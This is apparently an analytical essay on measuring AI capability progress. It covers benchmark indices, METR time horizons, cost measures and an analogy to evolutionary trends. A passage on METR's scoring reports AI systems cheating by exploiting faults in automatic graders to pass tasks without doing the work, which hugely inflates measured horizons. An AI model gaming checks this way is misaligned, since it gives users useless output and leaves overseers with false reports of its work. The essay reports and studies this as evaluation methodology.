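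| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 25% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 33% |

The last column follows from geometry. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so the largest component must cover at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. Saturation is another possible cause of the fall. When all the models in a period score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which has no common factor. When Krakauer added models one at a time without removing the old ones, the largest component's share never fell below 90%. I think the later models may well be more specialised, but four are too few to establish that.

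A model's size can have a similar effect to its release date. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 sets of tasks, including logic puzzles and detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between sets was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's size, the average fell to 0.48. This drop is harder to interpret than the effect of dates because a larger size, unlike a later release date, probably makes a model more capable. It could do so by improving one general ability.

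Burnham describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want all of them. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

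The ECI would rise in either world. But in the contingent world, a higher ECI would be poor evidence about any skill the benchmarks don't test, and the index would keep rising only as long as developers kept funding each improvement.

### Models with several abilities

Kearns proposes a *structured capabilities model*, in which a model's size affects several separate capabilities and these produce the scores. In simplified form,

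capability = *w* × log(size) + individual variation,

score = loading × capability + measurement error.

The loading measures how much a task relies on the capability. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out the first equation, and Kearns argues that its largest factor is therefore mostly a proxy for size. Methods that predict scores from size usually leave out the measurement error. Kearns reports that the combined model fits the data better than factor analysis, even after a penalty for its extra complexity, and predicts scores on unfamiliar tasks better than the size-based methods.

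The evidence that benchmarks measure several abilities rather than one is stronger when people take the tests too. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy, but even well-educated people do no better than chance on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, unless they know the field. Many AI models do better on GPQA than on ARC-AGI. A single scale of ability and difficulty can't fit both results, because it would put the two benchmarks in the same order of difficulty for every test-taker.

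One extension of the ECI scores each test-taker on four abilities and includes several groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The abilities roughly match abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. On scientific knowledge, the best models scored above every human group. On abstract puzzles, they probably scored higher than average adults but lower than experts. The extension predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-ability version did.

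These gains required stronger assumptions. Only about 6% of the table had scores, and without further information different runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. For a stable answer, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the one before. The data can override the second assumption for any particular release, but a rise over time in the four abilities still partly reflects that assumption, whereas a rise in the ECI is purely a finding. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

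### Which benchmarks count, and how much

A single index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues tested this by removing benchmarks at random 100 times. Their original estimate was that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, on a scale where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. After the removals, the median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The upward trend therefore does not depend on a few unusual benchmarks, though its speed can change by about a fifth in either direction.

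Randomly removing tests can't show how the results would change if the collection included more tests of a kind it mostly lacks, such as long projects with unclear goals. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering.

The researchers also looked for signs that AI companies had tuned their models to well-known benchmarks. They estimated capabilities separately from recent benchmarks on which a leading company had published a result and from those on which none had. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, which is less than three months of progress at the average rate and could well be luck. This comparison would also miss any tuning that improved scores on both groups. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, paid for the study and employed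 two of its five authors, but the code is public.

Weighting is a separate problem. The ECI uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice, even if every model's answers stayed the same. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.6 on a programming benchmark and B leads A by 1.0 on a mathematics benchmark, both in log-odds. If the slopes and noise are equal, B is ahead by 0.2 on average. If the programming benchmark is split into two that each give the same result, A is ahead by about 0.07.

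Burnham's analysis includes FrontierMath twice, treating its hardest problems as one benchmark and the rest as another. That may be reasonable, since the two parts differ greatly in difficulty, but it is a judgement about how much weight advanced mathematics should have.

Ho and colleagues would like to use answers to individual questions, which are not available for many benchmarks. This would solve the splitting problem, but if every question counted equally, benchmarks with more questions would get more weight. MMLU, a general knowledge test, would have about 47 times the weight of FrontierMath, because it has about 16,000 questions and FrontierMath has 338.

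The equation also gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape, from 0% to 100%, that varies only in position and steepness. But guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in a test can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If faulty problems limit a perfect programmer to 84% on SWE-bench Verified, a curve that rises to 100% will make the missing 16 points look like a lack of capability.

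Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two versions fitted about equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation. This is reassuring for predicting scores, but it means the data do not show which curve, and therefore which spacing between models, is right.

### When benchmarks disagree about the order

One might try to avoid these problems by using only the order of the models on each test and treating each test as a voter. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this can't work in general. If there are at least three candidates and two voters, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

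- It turns every possible set of votes into a complete ranking without contradictions.
- If every voter prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two, and not on where they put anyone else.
- No single voter always decides the result.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from HELM, a set of evaluations that records the accuracy, speed and length of a model's answers. These three measures are the voters, and shorter answers count as better. On formal logic questions, the measures ranked three models as follows.

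| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle and can't rank the three models. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they searched.

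Averaging the ranks avoids circular rankings but breaks the third condition. On questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than either. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 moved above Claude overall. The researchers found similar swaps in 44 subjects.

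Arrow's theorem assumes that any set of votes is possible, but real benchmarks may never produce the ones that cause problems. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be put in an order where the results on each measure rise to a single peak and then fall. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tried, or about 41%. Accuracy, speed and brevity conflict with one another, so benchmarks that all measure accuracy should disagree less often.

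In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied the theorem to collections of tasks and described a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more varied the tests are, the more likely they are to rank models differently, and the more easily a small change in the collection can alter the overall ranking. Near-identical tests would give a very stable ranking but measure very little.

The ECI gives each model a number, so its rankings are never circular. Arrow's theorem does not apply to it directly, because the ECI uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But those gaps are comparable across benchmarks only through the link function. The ECI also fails the third condition, because adding a model can change the estimated slopes and difficulties, which can reverse the order of two other models.

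For claims about progress, this matters most when two models are close, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are. If a newer model beats an older one on every test, any rule that meets the second condition ranks the newer one first.

### A changing basket

Economists have a related problem when they measure inflation by pricing a basket of goods, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. Suppose a household buys ten loaves of bread and ten bus rides at £1 each. The next year, bread costs £2 and bus rides still cost £1, so the household buys five loaves and fifteen rides. The price of the old basket has risen 50%, from £20 to £30. The new basket would have cost £20 a year earlier and now costs £25, a rise of 25%. Both figures are correct, and economists often report something in between.

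AI benchmarks have the same ambiguity. The best models now have little room to improve on the tests people used in 2023, but they have gained a great deal on recent tests.

When the basket of goods keeps changing, statisticians can *chain* the index by comparing each year with the next, using the goods sold in both, and multiplying the results. The ECI similarly links old and new benchmarks through models tested on both, but it fits all the links at once instead of one year at a time.

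Chaining can introduce its own errors. Suppose bread returns to £1 in the third year. The cost of the second year's basket then falls by 20%, from £25 to £20. An index that uses each year's basket to measure the next change multiplies 1.5 by 0.8 to get 1.2, so it shows prices 20% above where they started, although every price is back at its original level. Economists call this *chain drift*.

Something similar could happen with three generations of AI models that are equally capable overall, if developers trained each one for the tests of its own year. Each generation would seem better than the one before it if researchers compared neighbouring generations mainly on the newest tests, and worse if they used mainly the oldest.

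Krakauer notes that designers create benchmarks with current models in mind and companies then train for them, a feedback loop that human intelligence tests lack. Krakauer's data also show that researchers did not run late models on early benchmarks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, a pattern that could push a chained index upwards. Ho and colleagues found a small difference between the two groups of benchmarks, which suggests that the effect is modest. Retesting old and new models together would be a better check.

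Comparisons across a long chain of benchmarks also depend on the links with the least data. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was 0.6 units ahead of GPT-3, and that GPT-5 was about 1.0 ahead of GPT-4. Many people had the impression that the first gap was larger. They may have noticed the later change less because OpenAI released several models in between, but the estimate for GPT-3 also rests on much sparser data.

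Price indices weight goods by household spending, so if households spend four times as much on food as on clothing, food prices get four times the weight. Epoch AI can't weight the ECI this way because it has no equivalent record of how much each skill matters. One could weight benchmarks by how often people use AI for each kind of work, but this would give almost no weight to rare uses with serious consequences, such as breaking into a power company's network.

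## Expressing capability in human time, computing power or money

An ECI point has no meaning outside the index, unlike the prices used to build a price index. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a unit that already has a true zero and equal steps, such as an hour, an arithmetic operation or a dollar. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do by how many hours they take a human. Other measures hold performance fixed and track how much computing power or money is needed to reach it.

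### From task lengths to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. METR first measures how long each task takes a person. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, with the same instructions and automatic scoring that the AI systems get. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

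The AI systems then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each system, METR fits the curve

log-odds of success = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*).

- *t* is the time the task takes a person, in minutes.
- *α* is higher for stronger systems.
- *β* is the slope, which controls how much the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles.

At 50% success the log-odds are 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. At 80% they are about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*). Suppose system A has an *α* of 4.2 and a *β* of 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

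The choice of a 50% threshold can change which system looks better. If system B has an *α* of 8 and a *β* of 1.2, its horizons are about 102 minutes at 50% and 46 minutes at 80%. B therefore trails system A at 50% but leads it at 80%. The choice also mattered for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its 50% horizon on METR's older suite was a record 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as earlier models'.

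These reversals may partly be noise in the slopes. Alexander Barry, working for METR, tried giving every system the same slope, so that systems rank in the same order by their 50% and 80% horizons. Drew Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version usually predicts new results better than separate slopes do.

Systems also tend to pass some tasks of a given length every time and fail others every time, so trying again often doesn't help. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system passes each task of that length on half its attempts. If the curve gave a system's actual chance of passing each task, all of its attempts at a task should have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that they do in 83%.

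### Whose minutes

The horizon's length depends on which people METR timed. Gregory Lewis notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the recruited ones on tasks that came from maintaining METR's code. If METR's engineers were ten times as fast on every task, using their times would make every horizon a tenth as long but leave the number of doublings unchanged.

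A speed advantage that varied with task length would matter more. Suppose specialists are twice as fast as the recruits on tasks that take the recruits 10 minutes, and ten times as fast on tasks that take them 100 minutes. If a system's horizon grew from 10 minutes to 100 measured by the recruits' times, it would grow from 5 minutes to 10 measured by the specialists' times. The system improves by either measure, but by a factor of two instead of ten when specialists set the times.

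METR also has no usable measurement of how long people take on 29% of its 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead. For the other tasks, it leaves out failed attempts, which makes the recorded times too short if the people who would have taken longest tend to give up. This probably happens more on long tasks, which would make the best systems' horizons too short.

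Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace workers, because METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers on contrived tasks. METR's original paper acknowledges several ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. They never involve other autonomous agents, they seldom require people to conserve a scarce resource, and very few of them penalise mistakes. More realistic tasks would probably give shorter horizons, so a 12-hour horizon shouldn't be read as the ability to do any 12-hour job. But these differences don't show that horizons on realistic tasks would grow more slowly.

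### Where the suite runs out

The original paper estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's chart as four months, which fits the more recent systems better. When METR moved to its current suite in January 2026, it retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because testing them would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Any trend that starts in 2019 therefore combines results from two suites.

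The latest values are also the least certain. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR has more often had to guess how long the very long ones take humans. Lee (2026) adds in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

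Even so, the bottom of that interval is well above GPT-5's estimate of 3 hours 34 minutes. The data support ranking Opus 4.6 above GPT-5 much better than they support a specific ratio between the two, such as three or eighteen. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, reporting only "at least 16 hours" and warning that its task suite could not reliably measure anything longer.

How METR scores cheating can matter even more than the shortage of long tasks. A system cheats if it passes a task's automatic check without doing the intended work, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR's June 2026 reading for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when runs with cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. A third way of scoring those runs gave 71 hours.

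The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about a year and a half of progress. The lowest figure is slightly below the 11 hours 59 minutes of Opus 4.6, an older model, so whether Sol appears to improve on Opus 4.6 depends on the scoring rule.

Neither counting cheated runs as successes nor counting them as failures is obviously right. A faked pass is useless to a user who wants working software, but the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Excluding cheated runs avoids both problems only if those tasks were about as hard as the rest. If models cheat mainly on tasks they can't do, excluding those runs removes mostly failures and makes the estimated time horizon too long.

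The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues should help establish the best systems' upper limits, although the human completion times for these tasks are estimates. They do not resolve how to score work with no clear right answer, such as judging philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the update's more creative tasks and said researchers need to do much more work to understand the results.

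### Ten times longer is not always the same gain

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In their re-analysis of October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing log₂(*t*) with a *spline*, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces that can bend to fit the data:

log-odds of success = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂(*t*)).

The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is the same for every system and never decreases as human time increases, so longer tasks can't be easier on average. In a more elaborate version, each task has its own difficulty, which equals *f* for a task of that length plus one adjustment shared by similar tasks and another specific to the task.

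The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 3. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of task length adds 1 unit of difficulty outside the flat stretch and 0.1 units inside it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 then requires about 0.33 units of extra ability, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires about 3.3. Both gains cover the same distance on METR's logarithmic chart, so a system could cross the flat stretch with a small improvement and appear to have made a large one.

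To check that the bend was not an accident of the data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four at a time and predicted results on the fifth. Both of their models predicted more accurately than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, although for most individual systems the difference was within the margin of error.

The bend changes the estimates most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those from the time of GPT-4. Some of these new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The flat stretch is therefore a reason to distrust comparisons between early and recent growth, but it hardly affects the estimates for today's best models, for which the old and new curves nearly coincide.

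Nguyen and Fithian then left human time out of the final step and plotted each system's ability, *α*, directly. After they chose a zero point and unit to match METR's logarithmic chart, the abilities accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's published values and matched those values more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons did.

This happens because a system's ability depends on its results on every task, not just those near its horizon, and the straight line fits the whole suite fairly well. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The result also supports using doublings to compare gains within the suite, since equal steps in *α* always change the log-odds by the same amount. But it gives no reason to think the same relation holds for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve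 could flatten or steepen again beyond the current limit of about 30 hours.

### Counting right answers

METR could get nearly the same information by counting how many tasks each system passes. Lewis found that the horizon roughly doubles with each extra 6 percentage points of total score, so steady gains in score become accelerating gains in hours. For example, if a system that scores 60% has a horizon of 4 hours, one that scores 66% should have a horizon of 8 hours, and one that scores 72% should have a horizon of 16 hours.

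This is because METR gives every system the whole suite, so the number of right answers contains nearly all the information about a system's ability, and in METR's equation ability is the logarithm of the horizon. Lewis acknowledges that this was not inevitable, since METR timed people independently of the AI results and the times could have been a poor guide to which tasks are hard for AI systems.

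He suggests that the exponential growth comes from the time people need, which may rise exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. A mathematics PhD student might answer in an hour an exam question that would take a layman weeks with the textbooks. If so, a steady rise in an AI system's ability would produce exponential growth in its horizon, and the shape of the curve would reflect human work as much as AI.

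Lewis also argues that treating minutes as amounts of capability has absurd consequences. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so the gain of 426 minutes between these two releases would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. The result is less extreme with the horizons at 80%, where the gain is about 40% as large as all earlier progress. He also considers the opposite view, that our intuitions compress large differences, much as a sound with ten times the energy seems only somewhat louder.

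His argument succeeds against treating minutes as a measure of capability in general. It is weaker against someone who wants to hand long programming tasks to an AI system and so has good reason to care about the minutes themselves. For that person, going from 5-hour tasks to 12-hour tasks may be a bigger advance than any before it.

Fitting one curve to tasks of very different kinds can make a model's horizon fall when its performance improves. The shortest tasks in the suite are single steps in software work, while most of the longer ones require many steps in a row. When someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, its horizon fell by about 25%. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the predicted success rate on hard ones. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis suspects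 that the transition between the two kinds of task also exaggerates the acceleration that appears in METR's series in 2024.

### Work where length predicts little

The method works only if human time predicts AI success. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied it to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer's ordinary interface, often with less reliable data. For questions about videos, they found only a weak correlation between human time and AI success, and doubted that the horizon was a sound measure there. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Matthias Mertens and colleagues also found in April 2026 that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a wide range of economically relevant tasks.

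When task length only weakly predicts success, small changes in performance cause large changes in the horizon. Suppose *β* is 0.05, so that doubling a task's length barely affects success. If a new system's success rate on tasks at the old horizon rises from 50% to 55%, the log-odds rise by 0.2. Its horizon grows by 0.2 ÷ 0.05, or four doublings, to 16 times its old length. With a *β* of 0.6, the same improvement would lengthen the horizon by only about 26%, so the 16-fold increase mostly reflects the flatness of the curve.

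Task length is a better guide inside AI companies, but it still leaves out a lot. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of a task reduced success by 11 percentage points. The kind of work made a much larger difference, which a single time horizon for "research" would mostly hide. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. At October's rate, this gap is equivalent to making a task about 40 times as long, although the two kinds of work may also differ in length.

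A rough calculation from the table puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. Both figures are far below METR's for the best models, but they imply a doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's recent pace. Naam reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's data. He finds that the horizon for 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Both calculations show improvement, but its speed depends on the required reliability and the months compared.

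### The cost of a fixed result

An analyst who holds performance fixed only has to judge whether two systems perform equally well, not how much better one score is than another. If two systems get the same benchmark score and the newer one took a sixth as many arithmetic operations to train, training has become six times as efficient at reaching that score.

Ho and colleagues, who introduced the method behind the ECI, estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. Although computing power is an exact unit, the estimated trend is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no improvement, while a factor of 50 would cut the requirement 2,500-fold in two years.

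When no two systems have the same score, an analyst has to estimate how much computing power an older system would have needed to match a newer one. This estimate requires an assumption about how scores rise with computing power. Different assumptions can give different rates of progress, even when analysts agree on how many operations each system used.

Measured efficiency also depends on whether we count the computing power used to train a model or to run it. Suppose a company trains a small model for much longer than usual. Training takes twice as many operations as it did for an older model with the same score, but answering a question takes a tenth as many. Efficiency has halved if we count only training and risen tenfold if we count only use. A company whose model will answer billions of questions would call this progress, while a researcher who needs the model for a single experiment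 might not.

Efficiency gains also don't measure capability gains. Lewis imagines a model that matches Claude Mythos with a tenth of the computing power. Giving it as much computing power as Mythos would not necessarily make it ten times as capable, because nobody knows how capability grows with computing power. Tracking the cost of reaching a fixed target also misses new capabilities, because a system that solved a problem no earlier system could solve at any cost would leave the cost of older results unchanged.

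Money combines many kinds of cost in one measure, but prices also reflect market conditions. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of about 40 per year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whole benchmarks at a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a factor of about 3 per year to better algorithms.

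The price per token and the price per task can move in opposite directions. If the price per token falls by 90% but a new reasoning model uses twenty times as many tokens to answer a question, the answer costs twice as much. The price per task is the better measure for almost any customer.

The choice of period can also reverse a result. Zhu's August 2026 index compares how fast two prices have fallen, and which one fell faster depends on whether the window is 7 months or 13. This can happen whenever prices fall unevenly. Suppose two AI services had the following prices for the same job.

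| | 13 months ago | 7 months ago | Now | Fall over 7 months | Fall over 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | $16 | $2 | $1 | 50% | 94% |
| Service B | $8 | $4 | $1 | 75% | 88% |

B's price has fallen faster than A's over 7 months but more slowly over 13. Both services became cheaper over either window, so the choice of window changes only which price fell faster. An analyst who reported only one window could use correct arithmetic to support either side of an argument about which kind of AI was improving faster.

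### What people would pay

METR has also tried to express improvement in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is better value than the humans only below that budget. Unlike a pass-or-fail test, the metric counts partial progress and includes the cost of running experiments.

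METR tested the idea on a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the main contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve on a highly optimised version. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

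The newer models did better, but the size of their horizons depends heavily on the assumed human wage. Suppose an agent can gain 0.5% for $625, 1% for $2,500 and 2% for $10,000. If people charge $2,500 for each 1%, the agent's horizon is $2,500, the amount at which both achieve the same gain. If the wage halves, people charge $1,250 for each 1%, and the horizon drops to $625, a quarter of its earlier value, although the agent has not changed. METR regards the human cost as very uncertain.

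Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI progress, because what people will pay for a better model shows how much it is worth to them, though not how much more capable it is. But the measured value can depend on what people are asked to give up. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. For a team that spends $10 million on computing and $4 million on staff over that period, the agents would be worth $3 million by the first answer and $1.6 million by the second.

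## Telling a direction from drift or a rising maximum

The frontier, whether measured in index points, hours or dollars, can keep rising even if new systems are no better on average than old ones, because more attempts produce more extreme results. Similarly, the most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived three billion years ago, but biologists have argued for decades about whether evolution favours complexity or a few lineages became complex by chance.

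### The argument over evolutionary progress

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the maximum complexity of life could rise without any general tendency toward complexity. Life began near the lowest possible complexity, so it had little room to become simpler. As species diversified, some were bound to end up more complex, even if each lineage was as likely to lose complexity as to gain it. Bacteria, which are close to the lower limit, are still the most common form of life. On this view, the rising maximum describes a few unusual species and is weak evidence about evolution in general.

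Gould also doubted that natural selection could push life in one direction for long. Selection adapts organisms to their surroundings, and over geological time those surroundings get hotter and colder, wetter and drier. A woolly mammoth coped with cold better than a modern elephant does, but it wasn't better overall.

Other critics objected to the word "progress". The philosopher Michael Ruse argued in *Monad to Man* (1996) that biologists had taken the idea from their societies' belief in social progress and read it into nature. *Is Evolution Progressive?* (Shanahan, 2004) reports that critics found the concept too human-centred, value-laden and subjective for science. The philosopher Elliott Sober defined progress as directional change plus values.

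The biologist Francisco Ayala proposed studying the two parts of that formula separately. Researchers can establish that brains got larger in some lineage without deciding whether larger brains are better. To call the change progress, they must also name a standard, such as the ability to gather information about the environment. Ayala also distinguished uniform progress, in which every later member of a series is better than every earlier one, from net progress, in which later members are better on average. In *Evolutionary Progress*, Shanahan (2012) thinks that defining "direction" and "improvement" carefully settles much of the debate and leaves room for a moderate form of progress.

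Richard Dawkins defended a stronger form in a 1997 review of Gould's book. He thought Gould had measured the wrong thing, and defined progress as the accumulation of features that fit a lineage to its own way of life. Arms races produce this kind of progress, as when faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which favour faster cheetahs, until some limit or catastrophe ends the race. If both improve equally, cheetahs catch the same share of gazelles as before, so a relative measure like an Elo rating would not show the improvement.

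In *The Selectionist Rationale for Evolutionary Progress*, Desmond argues against Gould's claim that drift can explain the trend toward complexity without selection. An organism with 1,000 genes, each in two versions, has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible genomes. Lineages that sampled them at random would almost never find a more complex design that worked, so selection must guide the small steps. Gould then has to assume that environments favouring complexity are as common as those penalising it, which Desmond considers just as speculative as assuming that most environments favour it.

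He proposes that variation in the environment favours organisms that can exploit it, as migrating birds exploit the seasons, so life spreads across a growing range of conditions. He presents this as an idealisation that need not produce a visible trend in the actual history of life. His objection shows that Gould's assumption of even odds needs evidence, but not that the odds favour an increase.

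### Passive and driven trends

In 1994 the palaeontologist Daniel McShea defined two terms that made the disagreement between the two sides testable. In a *driven trend*, most lineages tend to change in the same direction. In a *passive trend*, lineages have no such tendency, but the group can only spread one way because a limit blocks the other.

Suppose 16 lineages start at the lowest possible complexity, 0. At each step, a lineage is equally likely to gain or lose one unit, except that a lineage at 0 stays there instead of losing one. After four steps, we should expect six lineages at 0, four at 1, four at 2, one at 3 and one at 4. The average has risen to about 1.2 and the maximum to 4, even though no lineage ever had more than an even chance of gaining a unit.

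Fossils show no significant change in the size of horses for the first 35 million years of their history. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same and some shrank. Horses were once the textbook example of a driven trend towards larger size, but the same history would look like a trend towards small horses if a dwarf lineage had been the only survivor.

The answer can also depend on the group studied. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary Success*, notes that the maximum number of cell types has risen among animals, while the number of skull bones has fallen among vertebrates. Biologists have proposed about twenty trends that might cover much or all of the history of life. According to McShea, they have documented only three quantitatively at that scale: body size, the rate of energy use relative to mass, and the number of levels of parts within parts.

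McShea devised three tests to tell passive trends from driven ones. The simplest is to check whether the minimum rises. In a driven trend most lineages move up, so the bottom of the range should eventually empty, whereas in a passive trend it stays occupied. Emptying can take a while. If three quarters of the steps in the example went up, about 11% of lineages would still be at 0 after four steps.

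A more powerful test is to check whether descendants exceed their ancestors more often than not. This works only if the ancestors are well away from the minimum, because, as *Evolutionary Trends* explains, the descendants of an ancestor near it will very probably be more complex in either kind of trend. John Alroy compared North American fossil mammals in this way and found that new species were on average about 9% heavier than older species in the same genus, which suggests a driven trend. David Jablonski found no general tendency towards larger size among Cretaceous molluscs.

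The last test uses the distribution within subgroups. A passive trend gives the whole group a long tail on the side away from the limit, but a subgroup far from the limit should spread evenly in both directions. In a driven trend, the forces that skew the whole group also act on the subgroups, so the subgroups should have the same long tail.

In *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, Mix (2022) objects that calling trends "passive" or "driven", as McShea does, moves too quickly to causes. He instead calls a change a *minimal trend* if it is larger than sampling error could produce, and a *directed trend* if it is larger than error and drift together could produce. Desmond reads McShea's terms as purely statistical, so part of the dispute is about words. The dispute matters less for AI, where nobody has to infer the cause from the pattern. Developers are obviously trying to raise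 scores, and the open question is how often they succeed.

### How often fossils show a direction

Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, tested for direction within single lineages by fitting statistical models to more than 250 fossil sequences, each following one trait through time.

- In a *random walk*, each step is random and the average step is zero. The model has one parameter, the variance of the steps.
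- In *directional change*, the steps are also random but their average is not zero. This adds a second parameter.
- In *stasis*, the trait fluctuates around a fixed value. The two parameters are that value and the size of the fluctuations.

A model with more parameters can always fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so Hunt penalised each extra parameter. His criterion is

AIC = −2 × log(likelihood) + 2 × number of parameters,

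with a correction for small samples. The likelihood is the probability of the data under the model, and the lowest score wins.

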